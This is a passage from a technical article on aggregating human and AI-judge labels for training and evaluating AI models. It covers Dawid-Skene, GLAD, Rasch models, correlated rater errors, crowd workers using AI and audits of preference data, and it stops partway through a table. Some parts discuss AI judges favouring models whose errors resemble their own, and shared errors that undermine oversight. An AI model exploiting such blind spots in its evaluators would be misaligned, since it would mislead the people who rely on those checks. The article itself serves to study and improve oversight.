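so yes has a probability of 0.8, although the majority said no. With these accuracies, the best policy is to follow A on every item. That gives 90% accuracy, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

### Estimating error rates without correct labels

A developer doesn't know the 90% and 60% in advance, but can infer them from how often the raters agree. Two raters agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, then

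P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = ½ + ½(2a − 1)(2b − 1)

In the example, A agrees with both B and C on 58% of items, taken separately, while B and C agree on 52%. So (2a − 1)(2b − 1) and (2a − 1)(2c − 1) are both 0.16, and (2b − 1)(2c − 1) is 0.04. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so a = 0.9.

With only two raters, the developer would have one equation for two unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes this point about doctors, whose error rates can be estimated only when at least three of them judge independently. Its example uses three radiologists who assessed the same patients.

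The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make A right 10% of the time and B and C each right 40% of the time, with every true label reversed. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so the developer has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance.

This shortcut doesn't work when raters have different error rates for different labels. Dawid and Skene instead used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which goes back and forth between guessing the truth and guessing the error rates:

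1. For each item, start with the share of votes that each label received, and treat it as the probability that the label is true.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the confusion matrices. The estimate of e_j(c, k) is the total probability of c over the items that rater j labelled k, divided by the total probability of c over all the items she labelled. The average probability of c over all items gives π_c.
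3. Use Bayes' theorem with the new estimates to recalculate the probability of each true label on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the example with A, B and C, 1,000 items would typically produce these votes:

| Votes | Number of items | Probability that A is right, at the start | Probability that A is right, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 340 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
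| A and one other agree | 480 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| A disagrees with both others | 180 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The starting probabilities give A an accuracy of (340 × 1 + 480 × 0.67 + 180 × 0.33)/1,000 = 0.72, and B and C an accuracy of 0.70. A is slightly ahead because the others outvote A less often. In the next round A's vote counts for a little more, which widens the gap. Four more rounds bring the estimates to 0.73 and 0.65, and getting close to 0.90 and 0.60 takes hundreds of rounds. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall.

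### What a confusion matrix can represent

These invented raters have three different habits. Each cell gives the percentages of items they call harmless, borderline and harmful:

| Rater | Truly harmless items | Truly borderline items | Truly harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 / 25 / 5 | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0 / 5 / 95 |
| Confuses two labels | 95 / 3 / 2 | 4 / 50 / 46 | 4 / 46 / 50 |
| Spammer | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

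When the strict rater calls an answer harmful, it may still be borderline, because she also calls 40% of borderline answers harmful. When she calls an answer harmless, it is 14 times as likely to be harmless as borderline, if both are equally common. The rater who confuses two labels still helps to identify harmless answers. The spammer's label doesn't affect the model's estimate, because the spammer is equally likely to give it whatever the correct label is. A rater who always swaps yes and no would be as useful as a perfect one, as long as the other raters' labels reveal the swap.

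A confusion matrix can't represent errors that depend on the item. The raters who shared a misconception were each right 82% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time on the topics it affected. The model therefore multiplies the odds in favour of any label one of these raters gives by 0.82/0.18, or 4.6. On the affected topics, the correct factor would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, which would lower those odds.

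A reward model may learn which topics mislead a rater, but the Dawid-Skene model uses only the labels and can't detect that pattern.

### Difficult items and joint training

GLAD, a model that Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, lets accuracy vary from item to item:

P(rater j labels item i correctly) = sigmoid(α_j × β_i)

Here α_j is the rater's ability and β_i, which is always positive, measures how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1. The model therefore gives little weight to even a good rater's vote on a hard item.

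However, difficulty in GLAD only moves a rater's accuracy towards chance. Since β is positive, a rater with positive ability has a better than even chance of being right on any question, so no value of β can describe a question that most competent raters get wrong. If nearly all of them choose the same wrong answer, GLAD estimates that the question was easy and labels that answer correct.

Vikas Raykar and colleagues (2010) trained a classifier on the content of the items while estimating the raters' accuracy. Their method uses the classifier's prediction for each item in place of the shared starting probability π. Suppose the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 10% in the example where A disagrees with B and C. The odds of "yes" fall from 4 to 4 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.44, which is a probability of 31%. After each round, the method retrains the classifier on the updated probabilities.

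The classifier acts as an extra rater that labels every item. This helps when most items have only one or two labels, because the classifier can compare a rater's labels with those on similar items. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested a similar method on real crowd labels, estimating worker reliability while training a language model.

Joint training can also strengthen a shared error. If most raters overrate long answers, the classifier can learn the same bias from the text. The method then estimates that the few raters who do not share the bias are unreliable and gives their labels less weight.

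### Severity, halo and central tendency

Researchers in psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, have long studied the habits of people who grade exams. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) extends the study of two of these habits to AI evaluation. The first is severity or leniency, which means giving lower or higher scores than other raters whatever the quality of the answer. The second is central tendency, which means avoiding the ends of the scale, so that good and bad answers look more alike.

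They separate a rater's habits from an answer's quality with the many-facet Rasch model:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability of score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how demanding the criterion is, and ρ is the rater's severity. The thresholds τ_k describe how she divides the scale. If θ − δ is 1 and the threshold is 0, a rater of average severity favours the higher score by 2.7 to 1, while a rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either score. Central tendency appears as widely spaced thresholds, which make the middle scores cover a wide range of quality.

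The term "severity" can be confusing when a high score is bad. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to hate speech, a more severe rater needs stronger evidence before calling a comment hateful, so she flags fewer comments.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles. The raters scored accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also showed strong central tendency. T5, a model trained without human feedback, had the highest average score. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish corrected for these rater tendencies, two models trained with RLHF ranked highest, above the summaries written by people.

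The change in ranking is weaker evidence than the differences between raters. Most raters scored the summaries from all 19 sources for each article they handled, so a harsh rater would lower every source's average by a similar amount. Severity alone should have changed the ranking little. The researchers also had to fit the formula separately for each source, because a version covering all of them didn't work. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

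Halo is the tendency to let a general impression affect scores for specific qualities. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, for example, crowd workers marked more factual errors in answers that didn't fit the prompt. Halo is hard to measure because good answers often really are good in several ways. Scores for the four qualities of the summaries were closely related, but this could be because of halo or because accurate summaries were also more coherent.

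The standard formulas also assume that a rater's habits stay fixed. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises earlier models for assuming that a rater is equally severe with every person assessed and that the order of rating doesn't affect severity. The English mammogram readers who recalled fewer women as a session went on would violate the assumption about order.

A rater's severity affects her scores but not her preference labels. If she adds 10 points to everything, her scores are all too high, but the 10 points cancel when she compares two answers. A habit such as favouring longer answers does affect preference labels.

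Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, provides a test with 1,394 people who scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each rater, he fitted a line that converts a reward model's score into her own:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj moved each rater's estimate towards the average of all raters. He multiplied its distance from that average by τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the variance of the estimate's error. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, the new distance is a quarter of the original.

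The typical error in predicting a rater's scores fell 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. Accuracy in predicting which of two answers people preferred stayed at 68.3%. It cannot change when every rater's line slopes upwards, because such a line keeps the answers in the same order.

### Continuous quality and AI judges

The Dawid-Skene model treats the scores on a five-point scale as five unrelated labels. It has no built-in knowledge that 4 is closer to 5 than to 1, so it has to estimate 5 × 4 = 20 probabilities for every rater. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces this to five by assuming that each item has a quality θ on a continuous scale:

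P(score ≥ k) = sigmoid(αθ − β_k)

α is the judge's reliability and the β_k are her thresholds. A lenient judge has low thresholds. If α is close to zero, the judge's scores barely depend on quality. The weight of a judge's score grows with α², so a judge who is half as reliable gets about a quarter of the weight, other things being equal.

Ahn developed the method for panels of AI judges, language models that score other models' answers. AGORA uses only their scores to estimate the reliabilities and thresholds. It also uses correlations between qualities such as coherence and relevance, so that a score on one helps to estimate the other. Ahn formed 100 random panels of five judges and compared the combined scores with human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two ranked items identically:

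| Method | Summaries, 50 items | Summaries, all 1,600 | Dialogue, 50 items | Dialogue, all 360 | Translations, 50 items | Translations, all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| GLAD | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.718 | 0.712 | 0.445 | 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

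With 50 items, the Dawid-Skene model did worse than a plain average on all three datasets, because it had too little data to estimate so many probabilities. With all the items, it did better than the average. AGORA did best throughout, but its lead over the Dawid-Skene model nearly vanished on the large translation dataset. Ahn also proves that the benefit of weighting depends on how much the judges differ in reliability, so weighting doesn't help if they are all equally reliable.

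However, a panel could score better on this test because it shares people's preference for long summaries. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias shared by all the judges.

### Variable rationality in preference models

For preference labels, researchers can describe a rater's reliability by adding a number β, often called rationality, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

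When β is 0, the rater chooses at random. The larger β is, the more consistently she picks the higher-scoring answer. Some earlier methods gave each rater her own β, which handles careless raters. But since β isn't negative, the formula models a biased rater as a noisy one who still leans towards the better answer.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method then calculates

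β = sigmoid(k × (t − D))

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls.

Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If β is 1 for everyone, the correct answer scores 1.1 points below the biased one. Using another β for everyone changes the size of the gap but not the order. If the detector sets β to 0.1 for the three biased choices and 0.9 for the correct one, the correct answer scores about 1.7 points above the biased one.

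The researchers tested this on thousands of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, with three biased labels for every correct one. Before fine-tuning, their main language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. That figure was about 2% after ordinary training on the biased labels and 67.6% after training with variable β.

Much of this gain comes from the detector's ability to recognise the bias. For the types of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For types that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most 1 point higher. The labels were simulated, and the questions had known answers. The method would help little on questions where the detector shares the raters' bias.

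### When a model can learn one rater's habit

A model can learn an individual rater's habit only if its data identifies the rater or lets it infer who the rater is. Otherwise it learns only the average of the raters' habits, as it would with any other hidden influence on the ratings.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method called low-rank reward modelling, which uses preference labels marked with the rater's identity. The reward model learns a small set of scores that everyone shares, and each rater gets her own weights:

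r_j(answer) = w_j1 × v_1(answer) + … + w_jK × v_K(answer)

One of the shared scores might measure detail and another caution. For a new rater, the model needs to learn only the weights, which may take very few comparisons.

Knowing a rater's demographic group is a poor substitute for knowing which rater she is. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the differences between raters' lines. The only reliable link was between gender and the offset, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation.

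Models can sometimes infer a worker's identity from the data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language datasets with examples written by crowd workers. Models were more accurate when given the identity of each example's writer, and they could recognise the most productive workers from the text alone. They often did worse on examples by workers not represented in the training data. The researchers therefore recommend using different workers for training and test data, because otherwise a model that has learned the writers' habits would appear to have learned the task.

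When a rater only picks between two answers, the data contains much less information that could identify her. This may help explain why OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of new raters almost as well as those of raters they had trained on. But the tasks she is assigned can still identify her, for example if she labels every legal question.

A model can also be given a few of a rater's past choices instead of her name. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether one model can infer a new person's preferences from such examples. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 32 trained raters and 4,200 judgements on pairs of chatbot answers. Raters could prefer either answer or remain neutral. Language models received up to eight of a rater's earlier judgements, sometimes with her spoken explanations, and then predicted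 her choices on new pairs.

The best setup, which used eight examples with explanations, raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Across all setups, examples from the rater being predicted worked better than examples from other raters, by 2.8 and 4.4 points, so the models were learning something about the individual rater as well as how to do the task. Adding records of clicks and reading times often made the predictions worse.

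However, the models picked up little of what made each rater unusual. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the models predicted the rater's choice about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Overall, they did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts the rater's most frequent choice. The experiment used older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and didn't train them on the raters' labels, so current models with more data per rater may do better.

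The clearest personal habit was choosing "neutral". Across the ten raters who judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, the rate of choosing "neutral" on one task had a correlation of 0.73 with the rate on the other. A developer can detect this habit without a language model by counting each rater's labels.

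## Mistakes that many raters share

A developer can detect one rater's habit by comparing her labels with other people's, but the comparison fails if the others make the same mistakes. Two raters' errors are correlated when learning that one of them got an item wrong raises the chance that the other did too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two raters both accept the same false claim as

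P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each rater accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each rater accepts 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 4% when ρ is 0, 8.8% when ρ is 0.3, and 20% when ρ is 1.

The correlation ρ between raters' errors reflects whether those errors fall on the same items. A bias that adds one point to every score doesn't raise ρ, because the calculation first subtracts each rater's average error. Raters can therefore share a bias even when the correlation is low.

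### Why raters make the same mistake

Suppose that eight of ten raters approve an answer that recommends antibiotics for flu. Several things could explain this:

- The answer cites a convincing study that doesn't exist.
- The instructions tell raters to favour answers that recommend a treatment.
- The raters grew up where most people believe that antibiotics cure flu.
- Some raters saw their colleagues' labels and copied them.
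- The raters all asked the same AI assistant, and it was wrong.

Shared mistakes look the same in the labels whatever their cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding colleagues' labels prevents copying, and recruiting people from other places or professions may reduce the effect of a local belief. Neither helps if the instructions are at fault. A misleading item is harder to deal with because it will probably mislead new raters too, unless they know something the first group didn't.

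Suggestions from an AI assistant can make raters agree much more often. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, five workers labelled each quote. Without help, the five unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, they unanimously chose 38%. Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident. The higher agreement and confidence would suggest to a developer that the labels had improved, even if they had not.

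### The effective number of raters

If n raters' errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are as informative as 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent raters. A hundred are as informative as 3.26. As the number of raters grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so it never exceeds about 3.3 for these raters.

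Repeated ratings from the same rater are an extreme case of shared mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI models rate each item ten times and found that the ten ratings were as informative as between one and two independent ratings. For the most repetitive model, doubling the ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

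### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is right more than half the time and voters' errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows. This result explains much of the appeal of majority voting.

The table shows what happens when raters share errors. In both columns, each rater is right 70% of the time overall. In the last column, a fifth of the items are misleading. Raters are right on 30% of those and 80% of the rest, and their errors are otherwise independent.

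| Raters voting | Majority's accuracy, independent errors | Majority's accuracy, some items misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 80.3% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

When some items mislead most people, a group of nine raters does slightly better than a group of 101, because the smaller group sometimes gets a misleading item right by luck. A very large group gets right exactly the items that most people get right, here 80%.

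Voting fails on items where most raters are wrong. In the study by Epping and colleagues, a vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than students did individually. Correlation between raters' errors isn't enough to cause this. If raters judged 55% of the difficult items correctly instead of 30%, their errors would still be correlated, but a vote of a large enough group would get nearly everything right.

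### Correlations among people

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measured how much ten people's errors overlapped when they sorted 1,280 images into 16 categories. Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and appeared for a fifth of a second. The researchers applied Cohen's kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong, so 0 means two people's errors overlap only as much as chance predicts. The average across pairs of people was 0.331.

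When two people are equally accurate, this kappa equals the correlation between their errors. A value of 0.331 would then mean that a crowd of any size is no more useful than about three independent observers. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports a higher average of 0.489 for another vision task, which would lower that limit to about two observers. Individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so some combinations of people are much more useful than others.

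Raters' errors in reading seem less correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used three collections of language questions, such as whether one sentence implies another, with 100 human labels each. He estimates that ten people's labels carry as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 between their errors.

These estimates are probably too optimistic. Kohli treats the majority answer of the 100 people as correct, so a misconception that most of them hold counts as the right answer. He also draws the ten labels at random from the pooled answers to each question, which leaves out any extra correlation between people who share a background or copy each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters, whose predictions can eventually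 be checked against events. Preference labels seldom have reference answers, so a developer usually can't calculate this correlation for them.

### Crowd workers who use AI

Soon after ChatGPT's release, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were using language models to summarise medical research. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that 33–35% of summaries on Prolific, another platform, came from language models.

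Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to participants on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, because these participants pasted in text in certain patterns or said that they had used it. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also came from closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

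The suspected answers were more alike than the others. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist.

The researchers could not confirm who had used AI, and each platform's figure comes from about 50 people. The survey also mostly caught AI use in written answers. Only 67.4% of suspected users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although all the AI models the researchers tried got it right. Many suspected users had apparently clicked an answer themselves without reading carefully. A preference label also takes only a click, so raters may have less reason to ask an AI model for one. However, AI agents that can fill in a whole form were not yet widely available.

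A simple model shows how much the difference between platforms could matter. Suppose a fraction a of raters submit the same assistant's answers unchanged, the rest err independently, and everyone has the same error rate. The probability that two randomly chosen raters both use the assistant is a², which is also the average correlation between their errors. If 8% of raters use it, the correlation is 0.006 and a large crowd is equivalent to at most about 156 independent raters. That limit falls to about eight if 35% use it and to 1.4 if 84% do.

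Asking people not to use AI may work on some platforms. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked seemed to use it. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of responses were now useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

### Why the Dawid-Skene model fails

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose that three raters answer yes-or-no questions and all get the same 20% wrong and the rest right. They agree on every question. The algorithm that fits the model starts from the vote shares, which are all 100%, so it first estimates that nobody makes mistakes. Recalculating the true labels from that estimate changes nothing, so the algorithm stops and rates all three raters as perfect, although their accuracy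 is 80%.

If a fourth rater who is always right joins them, she will disagree with the others on 20% of questions. The model will count her answer as wrong each time, so it will estimate her accuracy at 80% and theirs at 100%, the reverse of the true figures.

Less extreme correlation makes the model overconfident. Suppose yes and no are equally common answers, and three raters are each right 80% of the time. If all three say yes and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If they always make the same mistakes, the second and third votes add no information, and the odds are 4 to 1.

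In Kohli's tests with nine AI judges, the Dawid-Skene model was correct on 70.7% of items in one collection, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. In another collection, it was more accurate than the vote by 0.8 percentage points.

### Repairs and what they assume

Some statistical models drop the assumption of independence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use

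P(votes | true label) ∝ exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ)

where vⱼ is 1 if rater j votes yes and 0 if she votes no. The number hⱼ describes her own tendency to vote yes, and Wⱼₖ describes how strongly raters j and k tend to vote yes together. Both can depend on the true label.

This lets the pattern of agreement count as evidence. In one of their theoretical examples, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the true label is, but the judges mostly vote alike when the label is yes and split when it is no. These votes are useless to a method that assumes independence, while a method that uses agreement can label almost every item correctly if there are enough judges. Their method also beat the classical ones on three real tasks with six AI judges.

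EBCC, a model described in *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020), instead divides each true label into subtypes. For example, it might divide "wrong" into obviously wrong answers and persuasive ones that most raters mark as correct.

Both approaches assume that the dependence has a particular form and that the votes contain enough information to reveal it. They can't help with the three raters who always agree, because perfect raters would also always agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves more generally that an error common to all the AI judges in an ensemble can't be identified from their scores without outside information or further assumptions.

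Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows which claim is false. Gorbett and colleagues asked AI models separately about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose that two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those both also accept the true one. The check then proves 6 of the 10 shared errors. It misses the other 4 because at least one model rejected the true claim and so didn't contradict itself. A developer could use the same check on people, but it would miss any misconception they held consistently.

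Trusted reference labels measure rater accuracy more directly. If a developer obtains correct labels for 100 randomly chosen items, the three raters who always agree will be wrong about roughly 20 of them. The developer can then estimate their accuracy at 80%, give or take about 8 points, but can't identify their errors on other items. This method assumes that the reference labels are right, which is a strong assumption on questions where experts share the misconception. The sample must also cover the kinds of items that raters get wrong.

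The "surprisingly popular" method, devised by Drazen Prelec and colleagues, needs no reference labels. As *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) explains, everyone answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

Suppose the question is whether a famous city is its country's capital. If it is, 90% of people will say yes. If it isn't, 60% will still say yes, because they assume that the most famous city is the capital. People who aren't sure predict that between 60% and 90% of people will say yes. If the city isn't the capital, the actual 60% is below the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the method picks it, although most people said yes.

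The method assumes that people answer honestly and can realistically predict how others will answer. In practice, some raters have to know about the misconception. If none do, they might predict that 95% will say yes when 99% do, and the method then wrongly picks yes.

### AI models as extra raters

AI judges also make correlated errors, so adding them may not solve the problem of shared human misconceptions. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes on the first collection of questions. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% expected if their errors had been independent, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. The human majority defined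 the right answer, so the judges may have been right, and most people wrong, on some of the questions counted as errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on a legal exam. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

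Voting can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 AI judge configurations, equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel did better than any single judge. Voting can also help a developer who has no reference answers and so doesn't know which judge is best.

More capable models may be less independent of one another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Their measure of similarity resembles the one used by Geirhos and colleagues, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group that came from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. *Correlated Errors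 in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in other data.

Goel and colleagues report that question difficulty explained little of the trend, and that the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Faulty answer keys may also contribute, since capable models would agree on the right answer when the official answer is wrong.

They then asked nine models to judge written answers without seeing the solutions. Every judge rated models more highly when their mistakes resembled its own, even after they adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right more often, at 51% against 41%.

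Similarity also matters when one model labels training data for another. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, students gained more from a weaker supervisor's labels on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. This is only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model's errors less similar to another's without also changing its abilities. A plausible explanation is that a supervisor can't correct a mistake it shares with its student.

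Choosing models from different companies does little to prevent shared mistakes. When Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula for joint errors shows that much of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, which switching families doesn't necessarily lower.

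Combining people with AI models should help if they make different mistakes. In the 2020 image experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, a standard network's errors barely overlapped with people's (0.068). Newer models' mistakes may be more like people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports a correlation of 0.81 between which images Claude Opus 4.6 got right and how accurate people were on each image.

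### Does voting leave the learnable errors?

Majority voting removes most private errors and keeps those that most raters share. Suppose that 10% of items mislead every rater, and that raters independently get 20% of the other items wrong:

| Raters voting | Wrong labels | Share of wrong labels due to misleading items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 36% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 52% |
| 9 | 11.8% | 85% |

If something in the text makes these items misleading, a model can learn to make the same mistake on new items. Voting would then reduce the total number of errors in the labels, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be ones that a model can learn.

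Voting can also make a shared bias stronger. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the longer of two equally good answers, a majority of nine raters chooses it 73% of the time. The gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores therefore grows from 0.41 to 1.0. A developer can avoid this by training on all nine labels instead of the majority's choice.

But a model can't always learn an error that raters share. Suppose a software fault records the opposite of every rater's choice in one batch out of ten. The raters' labels are then all wrong on the same items, so voting can't correct them. If items are assigned to batches at random and the training data don't record the batch, the model can't tell from a new answer whether to reverse its judgement. If the raters are otherwise accurate, the model learns that the right answer is recorded as the winner 90% of the time, so it becomes less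 confident but still prefers the right answer.

The argument therefore holds only when the model's input contains some sign of what caused the shared error. This is true of many causes. A misleading citation is in the answer itself, and a bad instruction or a common misconception usually affects answers with particular content. The training data don't show that raters consulted an AI assistant, but a model can still learn to predict the assistant's mistakes from the prompt and answers, as it can with a deleted suggestion.

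## Audits of the preference data used in training

Majority voting keeps the errors that raters share, so a developer has to look for them in other ways. An audit of preference data examines labels that already exist, usually by one of four methods:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Give a rater the same item twice | Lapses, guesses and unstable opinions | Any error she makes both times |
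| Have an expert relabel a sample | Mistakes the expert recognises, even if all the raters made them | Mistakes the expert also makes |
| Regress labels on features of the answers | A lean towards length, tone or another listed feature | Features nobody listed, and whether the lean is justified |
| Search for contradictions | Sets of labels that can't all be right | Consistent errors, and which label in the set is wrong |

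A rater contradicts herself if she prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of scores fits all three choices. If she tossed a coin for each pair, such a contradiction would occur a quarter of the time, so a rate near 25% suggests guessing.

*SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers to scientific questions, combined two checks. It compared each expert's labels with those of a second expert in a similar field, and tested whether each expert's own judgements stayed the same over time.

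### Asking the same rater twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They agreed with their first choice 73.9% of the time when they had called that answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

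If a rater has a fixed preference on every pair and reports it correctly 80% of the time, two labels she gives the same pair will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, leaving ties aside. So about a fifth of these labels could misreport the rater's preference, even though people were judging answers to their own questions. The sample is small, so the true repeat rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

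The strength of raters' preferences may only weakly predict whether another rater will agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited HelpSteer3, a public set of preference labels, by setting one rater's label aside and comparing it with the others. That label agreed with the rest only 3.65 percentage points more often when the other raters' preferences were strong than when they were weak. An audit needs to test a verdict against labels that were not used to produce it. A second check reused the labels that had produced the overall verdict, so its finding of 100% agreement is circular.

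Chatbot Arena allows a different kind of repeat measurement because its voters judge many of the same fixed model versions for months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses these votes to study whether people's standards have risen. Such a study has to account for changes in the prompts and competing models, since either could make an unchanged model look worse.

### Agreement rates from 2022 to 2026

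The raters who labelled OpenAI's training data in 2022 agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared visitors' votes with the choices of two experts, who spent three to five minutes on each comparison. *VisionArena* (2024) did the same for questions about images, and *BigCodeArena* (2025) did so for programs, which the experts had to run before choosing.

Two datasets show how much rater agreement depends on the task. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive.

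| What people compared | Voters and experts | Experts, or other raters, with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B (*Chatbot Arena*) | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
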